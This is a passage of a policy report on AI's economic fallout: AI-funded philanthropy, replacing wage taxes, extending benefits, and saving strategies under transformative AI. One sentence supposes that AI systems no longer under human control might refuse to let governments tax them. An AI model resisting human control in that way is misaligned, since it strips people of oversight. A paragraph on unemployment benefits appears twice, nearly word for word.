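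Charities' accounts showed the effects by this spring. In a survey of 380 nonprofits with at least $5 million a year in funding, 39 per cent reported a deficit, up from 22 per cent in 2022, and almost three-quarters of chief executives reported more demand for their services, according to Axios. Unemployment was low throughout, but the year resembled one version of an AI boom in that share prices rose while consumer sentiment fell to its lowest annual level on record.

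### New fortunes from AI

The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders and staff have set aside or promised roughly $400 billion for charitable and public purposes. The table shows the main commitments. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated the figure for employees. The figure for the Public Benefit Fund is 5 per cent of Anthropic's value when it went public in November.

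| Source | Approximate value | What is already settled | What could still reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | A nonprofit already owns the assets | OpenAI's value; slow spending |
| Anthropic's seven founders | $112 billion | A public pledge to give 80 per cent of their equity | Share price; a change of mind |
| Anthropic's employees | $60 billion | Gifts already made, which the company matches | Share price; limits on selling |
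| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | An announcement in October | Stockholders' approval; decisions by the company |

The OpenAI Foundation, which controls the maker of ChatGPT, has the firmest claim to its money, because charity law requires a nonprofit to use its assets for its charitable purpose. But the law sets no deadline for doing so. Private foundations must spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation. It made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02 per cent of its roughly $167 billion in year-end assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that it has pledged $1 billion for the year that began in March, and $25 billion with no time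 frame. About $27 billion of its assets are rights to receive shares and the rest is equity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so the foundation has to sell some of its stake, borrow or collect dividends before it can give much away.

The pledge by Anthropic's founders is worth much more than when Fortune (2026) described it in January. Forbes then put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion. At the price of the public offering, the seven have promised $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. Founders can sign a promise like this without handing over any shares. The Giving Pledge, through which many billionaires have promised to give away at least half their wealth, describes itself as a moral commitment and not a legal contract.

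Anthropic's employees, by contrast, cannot take back gifts to a donor-advised fund, an account from which the donor recommends grants to charities, and about half of them take part in the company's matching programme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so how much they can give will depend largely on the share price then.

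Anthropic will keep more control over the Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a registered charity, and Anthropic had not said who would govern it, who would qualify for money or when it would pay out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the board can choose to add 2 per cent of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a baseline. The equity cannot pay for lobbying or political contributions.

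### How much of it donors might spend

The most quoted estimate of the annual amount comes from Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). She added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($220 billion at its May valuation), the Anthropic founders' pledge ($90 billion) and employees' gifts ($60 billion), and assumed that the holders would want to spend 10 per cent of the total each year, or $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and donors spent 15 per cent, the figure would be about $100 billion. Ransohoff calls it "napkin math" and describes the result as intended spending, which could be well above actual spending.

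The estimate depends most on the spending rate. At the 5 per cent minimum for private foundations, the same assets would yield $18.5 billion a year, and at the rate the ultra-rich gave in 2023 they would yield less than $2 billion. The estimate also depends on the OpenAI Foundation giving $22 billion a year, over twenty times its current pledge. But the asset values used may now be too low, because Anthropic's valuation has risen from $900 billion to about $1.5 trillion since May and the calculation leaves out the Public Benefit Fund.

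The giving record of earlier wealthy donors is a reason for doubt. Alex Hughes-Smith, who works for a foundation, would not "bet the farm" on these numbers given the record of the Giving Pledge (Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth. But he expects AI donors to move faster, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

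Donors also need organisations that can use the money. Ransohoff calculates that $50 billion a year would pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, which spends about $500 million a year finding and funding cost-effective health programmes. Cash payments are easier to scale up. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money straight to poor households, has spent this year arranging a supply of mobile phones, at about $15 each, so that many more people can receive payments.

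Little of this planning concerns people who lose their jobs in rich countries. The OpenAI Foundation's largest programmes are in disease research and what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety, young users and defences against biological threats. It also lists jobs and the economy among its priorities, and gave $40.5 million to 208 community nonprofits last year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Many Anthropic donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and favours global health, animal welfare and AI safety. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) suggests spending the new money on vaccines and care for mothers and newborns.

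The Public Benefit Fund comes closest to a safety net. Anthropic has named direct payments to specific groups as a possible use and has given the labour market as an example of an area where "bolder approaches may be needed". It has not announced a programme or a budget.

### How the amounts compare

The next table compares these sums with the revenue the US government would lose in the worst of RAND's scenarios, about 1.6 per cent of GDP a year. The table assumes a GDP of $32 trillion.

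| Annual amount | Billions of dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Added AI giving, lower estimate | 37 | 0.1% |
| Added AI giving, higher estimate | 100 | 0.3% |
| All donations to human services, 2025 | 99.5 | 0.3% |
| Government grants to nonprofits | at least 240 | at least 0.8% |
| Federal revenue lost, RAND's worst case | about 510 | 1.6% |
| All charitable giving, 2025 | 617 | 1.9% |

If donors spent every dollar on the same things as the government, AI giving would replace about 7 per cent of the lost revenue on the lower estimate and about 20 per cent on the higher one. To cover the whole loss, donations to human services would have to grow about sixfold. The government could borrow to cover part of the loss, so benefits would not fall by the full amount. But the revenue loss does not include the extra support that laid-off workers would claim.

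Another problem with relying on AI fortunes is that they might be smallest when public finances were worst. In RAND's worst case, competition forces AI prices down, so AI companies would earn little and their shares, which back nearly all of the pledges, would be worth much less. With monopoly prices, donors would have far more to give, and the loss of public revenue would be slightly smaller. OpenAI's revenue growth has already stalled once, with annualised revenue staying at about $50 billion from September to November, according to EconoTimes, and the company missed its own targets.

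Spread over fewer people, the $37 billion would still support about 1.5 million unemployed Americans for a year at the average state benefit of $465 a week. About 2 million people currently draw unemployment benefits, so this would be a substantial addition in an ordinary year, but not if lay-offs displaced several million people. Charities could do most for people who do not qualify for these benefits, such as self-employed workers and graduates who have never had a job.

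About 2 million people draw unemployment benefits, so that would add meaningfully to the system in an ordinary year, but not if lay-offs displaced several million. Charities could do most for people who don't qualify for these benefits, such as self-employed workers and graduates who have never had a job.

The same $37 billion would go much further abroad. It is more than half of what the United States spent on foreign aid in 2024, and a few hundred dollars can be a large share of a very poor household's yearly income. If AI donors follow their stated interests, they could replace much of the aid a government withdraws from the poorest countries, but very little of a rich country's pensions or unemployment pay.

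## How quickly governments could replace wage taxes and extend benefits

A legislature can raise an existing tax within weeks, and a country can usually introduce a new national tax in two or three years. Reaching agreement often takes much longer. By December 2026 the US Congress had passed none of the AI taxes and benefit extensions that its members had proposed. Governments that lenders trust could borrow to cover several years of delay if AI displaced a modest share of workers, but not if most wages disappeared.

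### From taxing wages to taxing spending, then machines

Economists generally advise governments to tax wages and spending, and to tax ordinary investment returns lightly because taxing them discourages saving. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how this advice would change if machines could do virtually all valuable work. Korinek has served as an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.

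In the first stage, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A tax on wages cannot raise more than workers earn, so the most it can raise shrinks towards zero along with labour's share of income. Consumption taxes then become the main source of revenue. The owner of a data centre would pay them when spending profits, even if the profits themselves were lightly taxed.

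A steady consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. Suppose a government introduces a 20 per cent tax on all spending. Savings of $120,000 now buy what $100,000 bought before, which is a loss to a pensioner who saved out of taxed wages. But the reward for saving does not change. If $120 grows to $126 in a year, it still buys 5 per cent more than it would have at the start, so the tax gives people no reason to save less.

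In the second stage, AI systems also use most of the output, for example by reinvesting it in chips, robots and power stations. People consume little of it, so a consumption tax raises too little, and governments have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because the more people take now, the less is left to grow. In the simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on this capital equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value consumption for each year it is delayed. Economists commonly put the discount rate at about 4 per cent.

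A short calculation shows why. Let capital grow at a rate g before tax, let people consume a fraction τ of it each year, and let each doubling of consumption add the same amount to their wellbeing. With a discount rate of ρ, total wellbeing is:

> (ln τ + ln K) / ρ + (g − τ) / ρ²

K is the starting capital. A higher tax raises the first term, because people consume more immediately, and lowers the second, because capital grows more slowly. The two effects balance when τ = ρ. This condition doesn't include the growth rate, so on these assumptions the best tax is the same whether AI capital grows by 10 or 50 per cent a year.

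Suppose the capital is worth 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4 in the first year and a 10 per cent tax gives them 10, but after about 15 years the lower tax pays more each year. Someone with no wages or savings might reasonably be unwilling to wait that long. The case for a 4 per cent tax therefore depends on people having enough to live on in the meantime.

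Weinzierl (2025), an economist who commented on a draft of the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, expects less trouble with the taxes. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl points out that most rich countries already have large consumption taxes, and that nearly all tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, whatever the theory recommends. Voters accept an economic system more readily when its biggest winners pay taxes, and Weinzierl thinks this could matter more than some lost investment. The second stage raises a harder problem. If people still control the AI systems, they can tax them. If they do not, it is unclear why the systems would allow anyone to tax them.

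### What each tax could raise

The table shows what the main options might raise in the United States, with a GDP of $32 trillion. For comparison, the worst of RAND's scenarios costs the federal government about $510 billion a year. The last column shows how long past changes took to go from a formal proposal to new rules.

| Option | What it taxes | Possible revenue per year | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
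| Value-added tax (VAT) at 5 per cent | Household spending | About $540 billion | Australia, 1998–2000: just under two years |
| Capital gains taxed like wages | Profit from selling assets | $100 billion or more | US tax law of 2017: seven weeks from bill to signature |
| Tax on economic rent at 50 per cent | Profit above a normal return | $100 billion per $200 billion of such profit | Britain's oil and gas levy, 2022: seven weeks |
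| Tax on AI use at 10 per cent | Sales of AI services | $5 billion from OpenAI's current sales | France's digital services tax, 2019: about four months |
| Public fund owning half of the large AI companies | Ownership | About $350 billion | Alaska's oil fund: six years from creation to first payment |

**Consumption taxes.** The United States has state sales taxes, but Brookings notes that consumption taxes provide only a small part of federal revenue. The $540 billion estimate is based on a VAT that covers half of household spending, with total household spending at about 68 per cent of GDP. Under a VAT, each firm charges tax on its sales and reclaims the tax it paid to suppliers, so two firms report most transactions. People still evade it through cash sales and false refund claims, and EU governments fail to collect between 7 and 10 per cent of the VAT they are owed.

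A country that already has a VAT can change the rate quickly. Germany cut its main rate in July 2020, four weeks after announcing the change. A federal country without a national VAT may need far longer. India took 17 years to agree on a national goods and services tax, largely because its states had their own taxes to protect, as American states do. Voters may also punish a government that introduces one. Canada's Conservatives introduced a similar tax in 1991 and fell from a majority to two seats in the 1993 election, though a recession and new regional parties also hurt them.

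**Taxes on profits and capital gains.** American employers pay 7.65 cents in payroll tax on each dollar of wages up to the Social Security cap, and nothing comparable on software. RAND suggests replacing that tax with a higher tax on company profits, which would remove the penalty for hiring but roughly double the effective tax rate on business income. Another of its options is a corporate tax that rises with profit per worker, so a firm earning $1 billion with 10,000 staff would pay a lower rate than one earning the same with 100. Companies could avoid this tax by splitting up or hiring low-paid staff, and it would also raise taxes on oil and property firms that have never replaced anyone with AI.

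Taxing long-term capital gains as ordinary income would cover about a fifth of the loss in RAND's worst case. Owners can postpone the tax by not selling, and when they die their heirs can sell without paying tax on the earlier gain. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* lists this exemption for heirs among the gaps to close, and argues that taxing capital properly matters more than any special tax on AI. If the government taxed AI's gains at ordinary rates, federal debt would fall below its current share of GDP.

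Companies also avoid tax by moving patents and software to subsidiaries abroad, a practice Price and Suresh want Congress to stop. But if competition forced AI prices down, there would be few profits to tax, at home or abroad. A government that had replaced payroll taxes with profit taxes would then be funding pensions from a weaker source, and a consumption tax would have served it better.

**Taxes on economic rent.** Economic rent is profit above what is needed to attract an investment, so taxing it should not discourage investment. Norway's shareholder model has taxed dividends and gains from shares on this principle since 2006. If someone buys shares for 100,000 kroner and the safe interest rate is 3 per cent, the first 3,000 kroner of income each year is free of personal tax. The owner pays about 38 per cent on anything above that, so the tax on a dividend of 12,000 kroner is about 3,400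 kroner. The company has already paid 22 per cent on its profits.

A tax on unusually high returns suits AI because it would fall mainly on the few owners whose shares did extremely well. But a government can only tax owners it can reach. Norwegians can defer the tax by keeping profits in a holding company, and some of the richest moved to Switzerland after taxes rose in 2022. Korinek and Lockwood add that economic rent is hard to identify, because an investor who backs ten companies and loses everything on nine may need a huge return on the tenth just to break even. A fair tax would have to refund losses as well as take a share of gains.

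In an emergency, governments use cruder taxes. Britain's 2022 levy took an extra 25 per cent of the profits oil and gas producers made from the day ministers announced it. Unlike North Sea gas fields, however, an AI company's software can move abroad.

**Taxes on AI, computing and robots.** Even a 10 per cent tax on all the AI industry's sales would raise little today. One attraction is that revenue would grow with AI use. But customers could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, and companies could reduce it by changing how their systems count tokens, the fragments of text by which they bill. To tax robots, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the term covers household machines such as dishwashers.

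Korinek and Lockwood would tax only consumers' use of AI in the first stage. If a hospital paid tax on the AI that reads its scans, it would use the AI less or pass on the cost, and the tax would build up at every step of production. They think taxes on computing hardware and robots make more sense in the second stage, when little else is left to tax.

Countries that buy AI from American firms face another obstacle because the United States treats taxes on its technology companies as an attack on its trade. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks because of it.

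### Owning the machines

A government can also take part-ownership of AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the tax would apply to companies with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million. They would have to separate their AI business from the rest and hand over half of any shares they issued later, including to staff. The fund would pay Americans 5 per cent of its value each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by the senator's office, adds that a seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block company decisions that hurt the public.

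Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 per person, which would supplement people's incomes but not be enough to live on. AI companies pay few dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares every year to raise the cash. Like AI founders' charitable pledges, the fund would lose value if competition destroyed the companies' profits.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expects that companies or shareholders could also challenge the bill's transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The Constitution lets Congress levy taxes but forbids it to take property without fair compensation, so a court would have to decide whether the transfer was a tax or a taking of property.

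Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has a milder plan in which the six largest AI companies would each give the government a 5 per cent stake. *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, by Hill and Menke, values these stakes at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or roughly $140 billion a year. Hill and Menke call this far too little and object that the sales would leave the fund empty. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which holds about $2.2 trillion and now contributes more to the budget than oil does. But Norway set up its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit only in 1996, and a fund that starts small needs decades of growth before it can support anyone.

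In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) make the economic case for spreading ownership. They argue that once AI can do all essential thinking work, most income will go to whoever owns the chips and robots it runs on, because these are scarce while software is easy to copy. On a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), inequality in American ownership of public shares is already above 0.9, compared with 0.42 for income before redistribution. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only two kinds of policy would reduce inequality for good. One is universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a share of the machines. The other is a basic income that is funded by taxing capital income and rises with it.

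Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption first because they want to raise revenue with the least harm to investment. Growiec and colleagues focus on who ends up with the income. An owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax for years and keeps getting richer, so a country that relied on this tax could fund its benefits while wealth, and the influence that comes with it, became more concentrated.

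A fund that paid each American $12,000 a year from a 4 per cent return would need $300,000 per person, or about $100 trillion in total, which is more than half of everything American households own. That share would be smaller if AI made capital more valuable. The closest thing the United States has enacted is a 2025 law that puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the money grew by 7 per cent a year, the child would have about $3,400 at 18.

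Public ownership has unusually broad political support, which might make it the quickest of these reforms to pass. Vice-President Vance says that Trump wants Americans to have a stake in AI companies and prefers "pre-distribution", or giving people assets rather than cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Malaysia's prime minister has asked two ministries to study a fund inspired by Sanders's proposal, but the government has not explained who would pay for it, according to *PM*, a report on the news site Lowyat.NET. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that one reason for the industry's interest is that a government that owns part of a company may be slower to regulate it.

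### Extending benefits

Governments could start new benefits faster than new taxes because they can borrow to fund them, as the US did under its emergency law of March 2020. Most current proposals build on unemployment insurance. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would allow up to 52 weeks of benefits instead of 26 if unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. At the average benefit of $469 a week, the extra 26 weeks would cost about $12,200 per person, or $61 billion for 5 million people.

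An automatic trigger avoids the need for a new vote in each crisis, but the unemployment rate that sets it off matters. At 8.5 per cent, about 7.5 million more Americans would be jobless than now, and state reserves could not support that many people for even the first 26 weeks. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist Washington think tank, combines automatic triggers with a national minimum for unemployment benefits, which would help most in states like Florida.

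Other plans support people after they find a new job. The economist Robert Litan has argued for this since 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. They suggested a limit of $10,000 a year for up to two years after the lay-off. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* now proposes insurance for workers displaced by AI.

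Wage insurance costs much less than a basic income. If the accounts clerk from the opening section earned $50,000 and found work at $35,000, a scheme that covered half the gap would pay $7,500 a year. A million such workers would cost $7.5 billion a year. There is also good evidence that it works from the United States, which once offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to imports. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, enough for the scheme to pay for itself. But wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find a job, so it suits a transition with plenty of new work and fails in the case that matters most here, where new work is scarce.

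*Resilient by Design* proposes two programmes. One would offer workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would pay everyone a small cash dividend, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the dividend if jobs became scarce across the economy, and starting small would mean the payment system was already in place.

The first programme would have to establish who lost a job because of AI, which could slow it down badly. Under the old scheme for workers hurt by imports, groups of workers had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade had contributed to their lay-offs. Equitable Growth (2026) concludes that American help for these workers largely failed even though people had seen the danger early, and that aid has to arrive quickly and match the scale of the losses. Proving the cause is even harder with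 AI, because an employer can stop hiring instead of laying people off. A bipartisan bill would at least make large companies report AI lay-offs, but it has stalled.

Weinzierl doubts that cash would be enough. He would use the revenue to pay people for work that the market does not reward, such as tasks that give them a sense of purpose, and for new projects like developing space. Anthropic, which has an interest in how governments respond, published a framework in June 2026 that ties stronger measures to more severe disruption and is meant to give society time to adapt.

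### Delay, flight and borrowing

| Proposal in Congress, 2025–26 | Main measure | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June 2026 | Half the stock of large AI companies | Yearly payments to Americans |
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, August 2026 | Tax on tokens that rises with unemployment | Creating jobs |
| Kelly, September 2026 | 5 per cent tax on digital advertising, tax on AI use, 50 per cent tax on excess profits | Retraining and other help for displaced workers |
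| Wyden, October 2026 | Longer unemployment benefits | No new tax reported |
| Warner and Hawley, 2025 | Reports of AI lay-offs | None |

These bills had mostly stalled by late October, with Republicans largely following Trump's hands-off approach, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, a Chinese-language account of New York Times reporting. The November elections improved their prospects. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both majorities fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a new AI tax will probably need Trump's signature until January 2029. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress, but AI companies can leave a state even more easily than a country.

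Capital mobility limits some taxes much more than others. A company can move its patents to Ireland and its founder can move to Switzerland, but neither can take the customers or land with them, or move a data centre quickly. Governments can also cooperate. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, and some began applying it in 2024. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals, including most of the leading AI companies, from its main provisions.

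ITIF argues that Congress should leave the tax base alone, because displaced workers will find new jobs, and should focus on training and on spreading AI through the economy. If ITIF is right about jobs, a tax designed for a world without wages would do needless harm. Korinek and Lockwood's advice to improve consumption taxes and build public stakes early would do less harm in that case. A government could replace part of an existing tax with a low-rate VAT, without raising total revenue, and could later increase the rate within weeks.

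If the loss of revenue is moderate, governments can borrow until new taxes and benefits are in place. The revenue lost in RAND's worst case and unemployment benefits for 5 million more people would together cost about 2 per cent of GDP a year. Five years of both would add roughly 10 per cent of GDP to the federal debt, and interest on that at 5 per cent would cost half a per cent of GDP a year. The United States could probably afford this, though interest rates would be higher.

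If AI wiped out half of federal revenue, a five-year delay in replacing it would add more than 40 percentage points of GDP to the federal debt, on top of what existing deficits would add. Lenders would have to believe that Congress would soon replace the lost taxes, and they could refuse to keep lending. American states could not borrow to cover the shortfall even in the moderate case, because of their balanced-budget rules.

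## How much to save, and in what form

If governments took years to replace wage taxes and extend benefits, many people who lost their jobs to AI would have to live on savings in the meantime. But transformative AI might make everyone rich, or kill everyone, and in either case their savings would be useless. People who expect it soon therefore disagree about whether to save more than usual or less. The answer also depends on a person's age, debts, tax position and country, so no general analysis can serve as financial advice.

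### Four views on saving

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said on a podcast in January 2026, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He expects AI and robots to end scarcity, so that people can have whatever they want without wages or savings. He admits he is more optimistic than most.

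*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (Levin, 2026) gives similar advice without assuming a good outcome. Levin thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches educated people at every mental task) will probably arrive within a decade and make the future either very good or very bad. Levin would take a family trip to Italy now, because it would add little to lives already full of luxuries in a good future, and in a bad one there might be nobody alive to go. Levin thinks that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050, but still recommends keeping some money for emergencies.

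A middle position is to save in proportion to the chance that transformative AI does not arrive before retirement. Someone who puts that chance at 60 per cent would save 60 per cent of what they otherwise would. Supporters of this rule accept that the amount it recommends is a little too low, and they make an exception for people who expect AI to take their job soon.

Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, would save more than usual as a buffer against a collapse in wages. Todd, a founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives further reasons in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. Spending 20 per cent more for five years might buy an extra holiday or so, whereas reaching old age without a pension would be a serious loss. Investment returns could also be very high while the world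 is short of money to build robots and data centres, and savings might grow a hundredfold. There might also be new things to buy, such as treatments that extend life.

Other people who expect great changes within a few years save for retirement as before. They reason that their own choices will hardly matter if everyone becomes rich or dies, so they plan for futures in which AI is about as important as the internet. One reply to critics of Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever* similarly recommends concentrating on futures that could last a long time and that a person's choices can affect. According to the reply, a chance of early death does make saving less worthwhile, but the effect is small unless that chance is high.

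### An example with numbers

Suppose someone earns 100 over a working life and saves s of it. The savings double by retirement, as they would in 20 years at 3.5 per cent a year after inflation, and the state adds a benefit of 20. The person spends 100 − s while working and 20 + 2s in retirement. Their utility is logarithmic, meaning that each 1 per cent rise in spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing, however much they already spend.

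Let p be the chance of an ordinary future. Otherwise savings make no difference, because of either abundance or disaster. The person chooses s to get the highest value of:

> ln(100 − s) + p × ln(20 + 2s)

The best choice is the point where saving one more unit costs as much wellbeing now as it is expected to add later:

> s = (100p − 10) / (1 + p)

The table also includes a third kind of future, in which savings matter and the state pays no benefit at all.

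| Ordinary future | Savings make no difference | Savings matter, no state benefit | Best amount to save | Amount under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 45 | 45 |
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 37.1 | 33.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 26.7 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 13.6 | 4.5 |

When the state benefit is secure, the proportional rule comes fairly close to the best amount. At even odds it gives 22.5, but the best amount is 26.7. The rule gives too little because someone who saves less is already spending more today, so each further unit of spending adds less to their wellbeing. When the chance of an ordinary future is below about 22 per cent, the rule gives too much, because the state benefit covers most of what the person would need in such an unlikely case.

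Much of the disagreement between Levin and the savers is about probabilities. In this example, someone who is 90 per cent sure that savings will make no difference should save nothing, while someone who thinks the odds are even should save more than half the usual amount. People who plan only for ordinary futures would save the full 45, which is too much unless they think other futures are unlikely.

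The example supports Todd's point that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. A person who must choose between saving 45 and saving nothing should save if the chance of an ordinary future is above 35 per cent. The example gives less support to the argument that high returns are a reason to save more. If savings grew tenfold instead of doubling, the best amount to save at even odds would rise only from 26.7 to 32, because each unit saved would buy more but the person would need fewer units. High returns would justify much more saving only if extra money kept its value to people as they grew rich. Todd thinks it might, if money could buy extra years of healthy life.

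Todd also cites the economist Robert Merton's model of lifetime saving, and reports that even a fairly large chance of money becoming useless justifies spending only 1 or 2 per cent more. How much that is depends on what the percentage refers to. In Merton's model, people spend a share of their total wealth each year, and that wealth includes the value of their future earnings. A yearly chance that money stops mattering works like extra impatience. A 50 per cent chance over 20 years is about 3.4 per cent a year, which raises yearly spending by 3.4 per cent of total wealth for someone with logarithmic utility, and by about 1.7 per cent for someone twice as averse to risk. On total wealth of $1 million, 1.7 per cent is $17,000 a year, which is a big change to most budgets.

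### Why a small chance of losing the benefit matters

In the table, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the futures where savings make no difference to a future with no state benefit raises the best amount to save from 26.7 to 32.5. Most of that increase comes from the greater chance that savings will be useful, since moving the same 10 points to an ordinary future would raise the best amount to 31.3. The missing benefit accounts for only the rest.

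The missing benefit matters much more to people who would otherwise save little. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of abundance or disaster saves nothing, because the state would provide 20 if they were wrong. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to an ordinary future would raise their saving to 8.3, while moving them to a future without benefits would raise it to 13.6. The second increase is larger because without savings or a benefit they would have nothing to live on, and no amount of extra spending in good times could make up for that.

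Partial cuts have a small effect by comparison. If retirement were certain to be ordinary but the state cut its benefit by 22 per cent, as American law would require when Social Security's reserve runs out, the best amount would rise only from 45 to about 46. The effect would be larger for someone whose benefit replaced more of their earnings.

A government that had stopped paying benefits might not protect savings either, but this is a smaller objection to saving than it might seem. If the crisis that ended benefits also halved the value of savings, the best amount to save in this example would stay the same, because each unit left would be worth twice as much to its owner. The form of the savings should change, however.

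### Saving as a race

People may also save more because others do. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to take over all human work at some unknown date. Productivity growth then jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI that replaced them. Maresca assumes that control depends on wealth on the day AI arrives:

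> household's share of AI labour is proportional to (its wealth ÷ average wealth)^λ

If λ is 0, every household gets the same share of AI labour, as if the government had given each one an AI worker that earned the household's old wage. If λ is 1, a household with 10 per cent more wealth gets 10 per cent more AI labour. If λ is 4, it gets 46 per cent more, and a household with half the average wealth gets a sixteenth as much as one with average wealth.

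Maresca took likely arrival dates for transformative AI from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus, and calculated what interest rates would be in the first year after households came to believe those dates.

| Interest rate in the first year | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year loan, Cotra's dates | 3.1% | 9.9% | 10.9% |
| One-year loan, Metaculus dates | 3.1% | 16.3% | 18.5% |
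| 30-year loan, Cotra's dates | 7.2% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 30-year loan, Metaculus dates | 5.7% | 12.5% | 15.4% |

Interest rates rise because only capital, such as machines and shares in companies, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. Someone who lends money instead of buying capital gets a smaller share, and wants a higher rate to make up for it. Households initially save about 80 per cent of output. With λ at 0, their saving is instead negative for the first 5 to 12 years, as they run down their capital because they expect to be much richer. Expected growth is the same in both cases, so the difference in saving comes from who will own the AI.

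No household in the model gains from the race to save, because all of them start equally rich and save equally. After years of consuming less, they end up with equal shares of AI labour. Each still has reason to save, since a household that stopped would lose its share to the others.

Maresca calls the saving rates extreme, and they are pushed up by the model's assumptions that AI arrives all at once, that households all hold the same beliefs, and that there is no public safety net. Actual interest rates are far below those in the model. Ten-year US government bonds pay about 5 per cent before inflation, so most investors either do not expect AI to take over all work or do not expect wealth to decide who benefits. The model gives people who do expect both a reason to own some capital. It also suggests that a believable public promise of a share in AI for everyone would remove much of the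 pressure to save.

### AI shares as insurance

A worker whose job is at risk from AI could buy shares in the companies likely to profit from it. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) calculates how much investors should be willing to pay for this protection. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from a specification and a set of tests. In the preface, Chen warns that the formal result about when investors would want to block AI is wrong as stated. The calculation of share prices does not depend on that result.

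In Chen's main case, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical investor's share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. AI companies pay 15 per cent of all dividends before the leap and 32 per cent after it, so their dividends more than triple, while those of other companies rise by a fifth.

| Chance of the leap per year | Chance that the leap kills everyone | Price of AI shares per $1 of yearly dividends | Price of other shares per $1 of yearly dividends |
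|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
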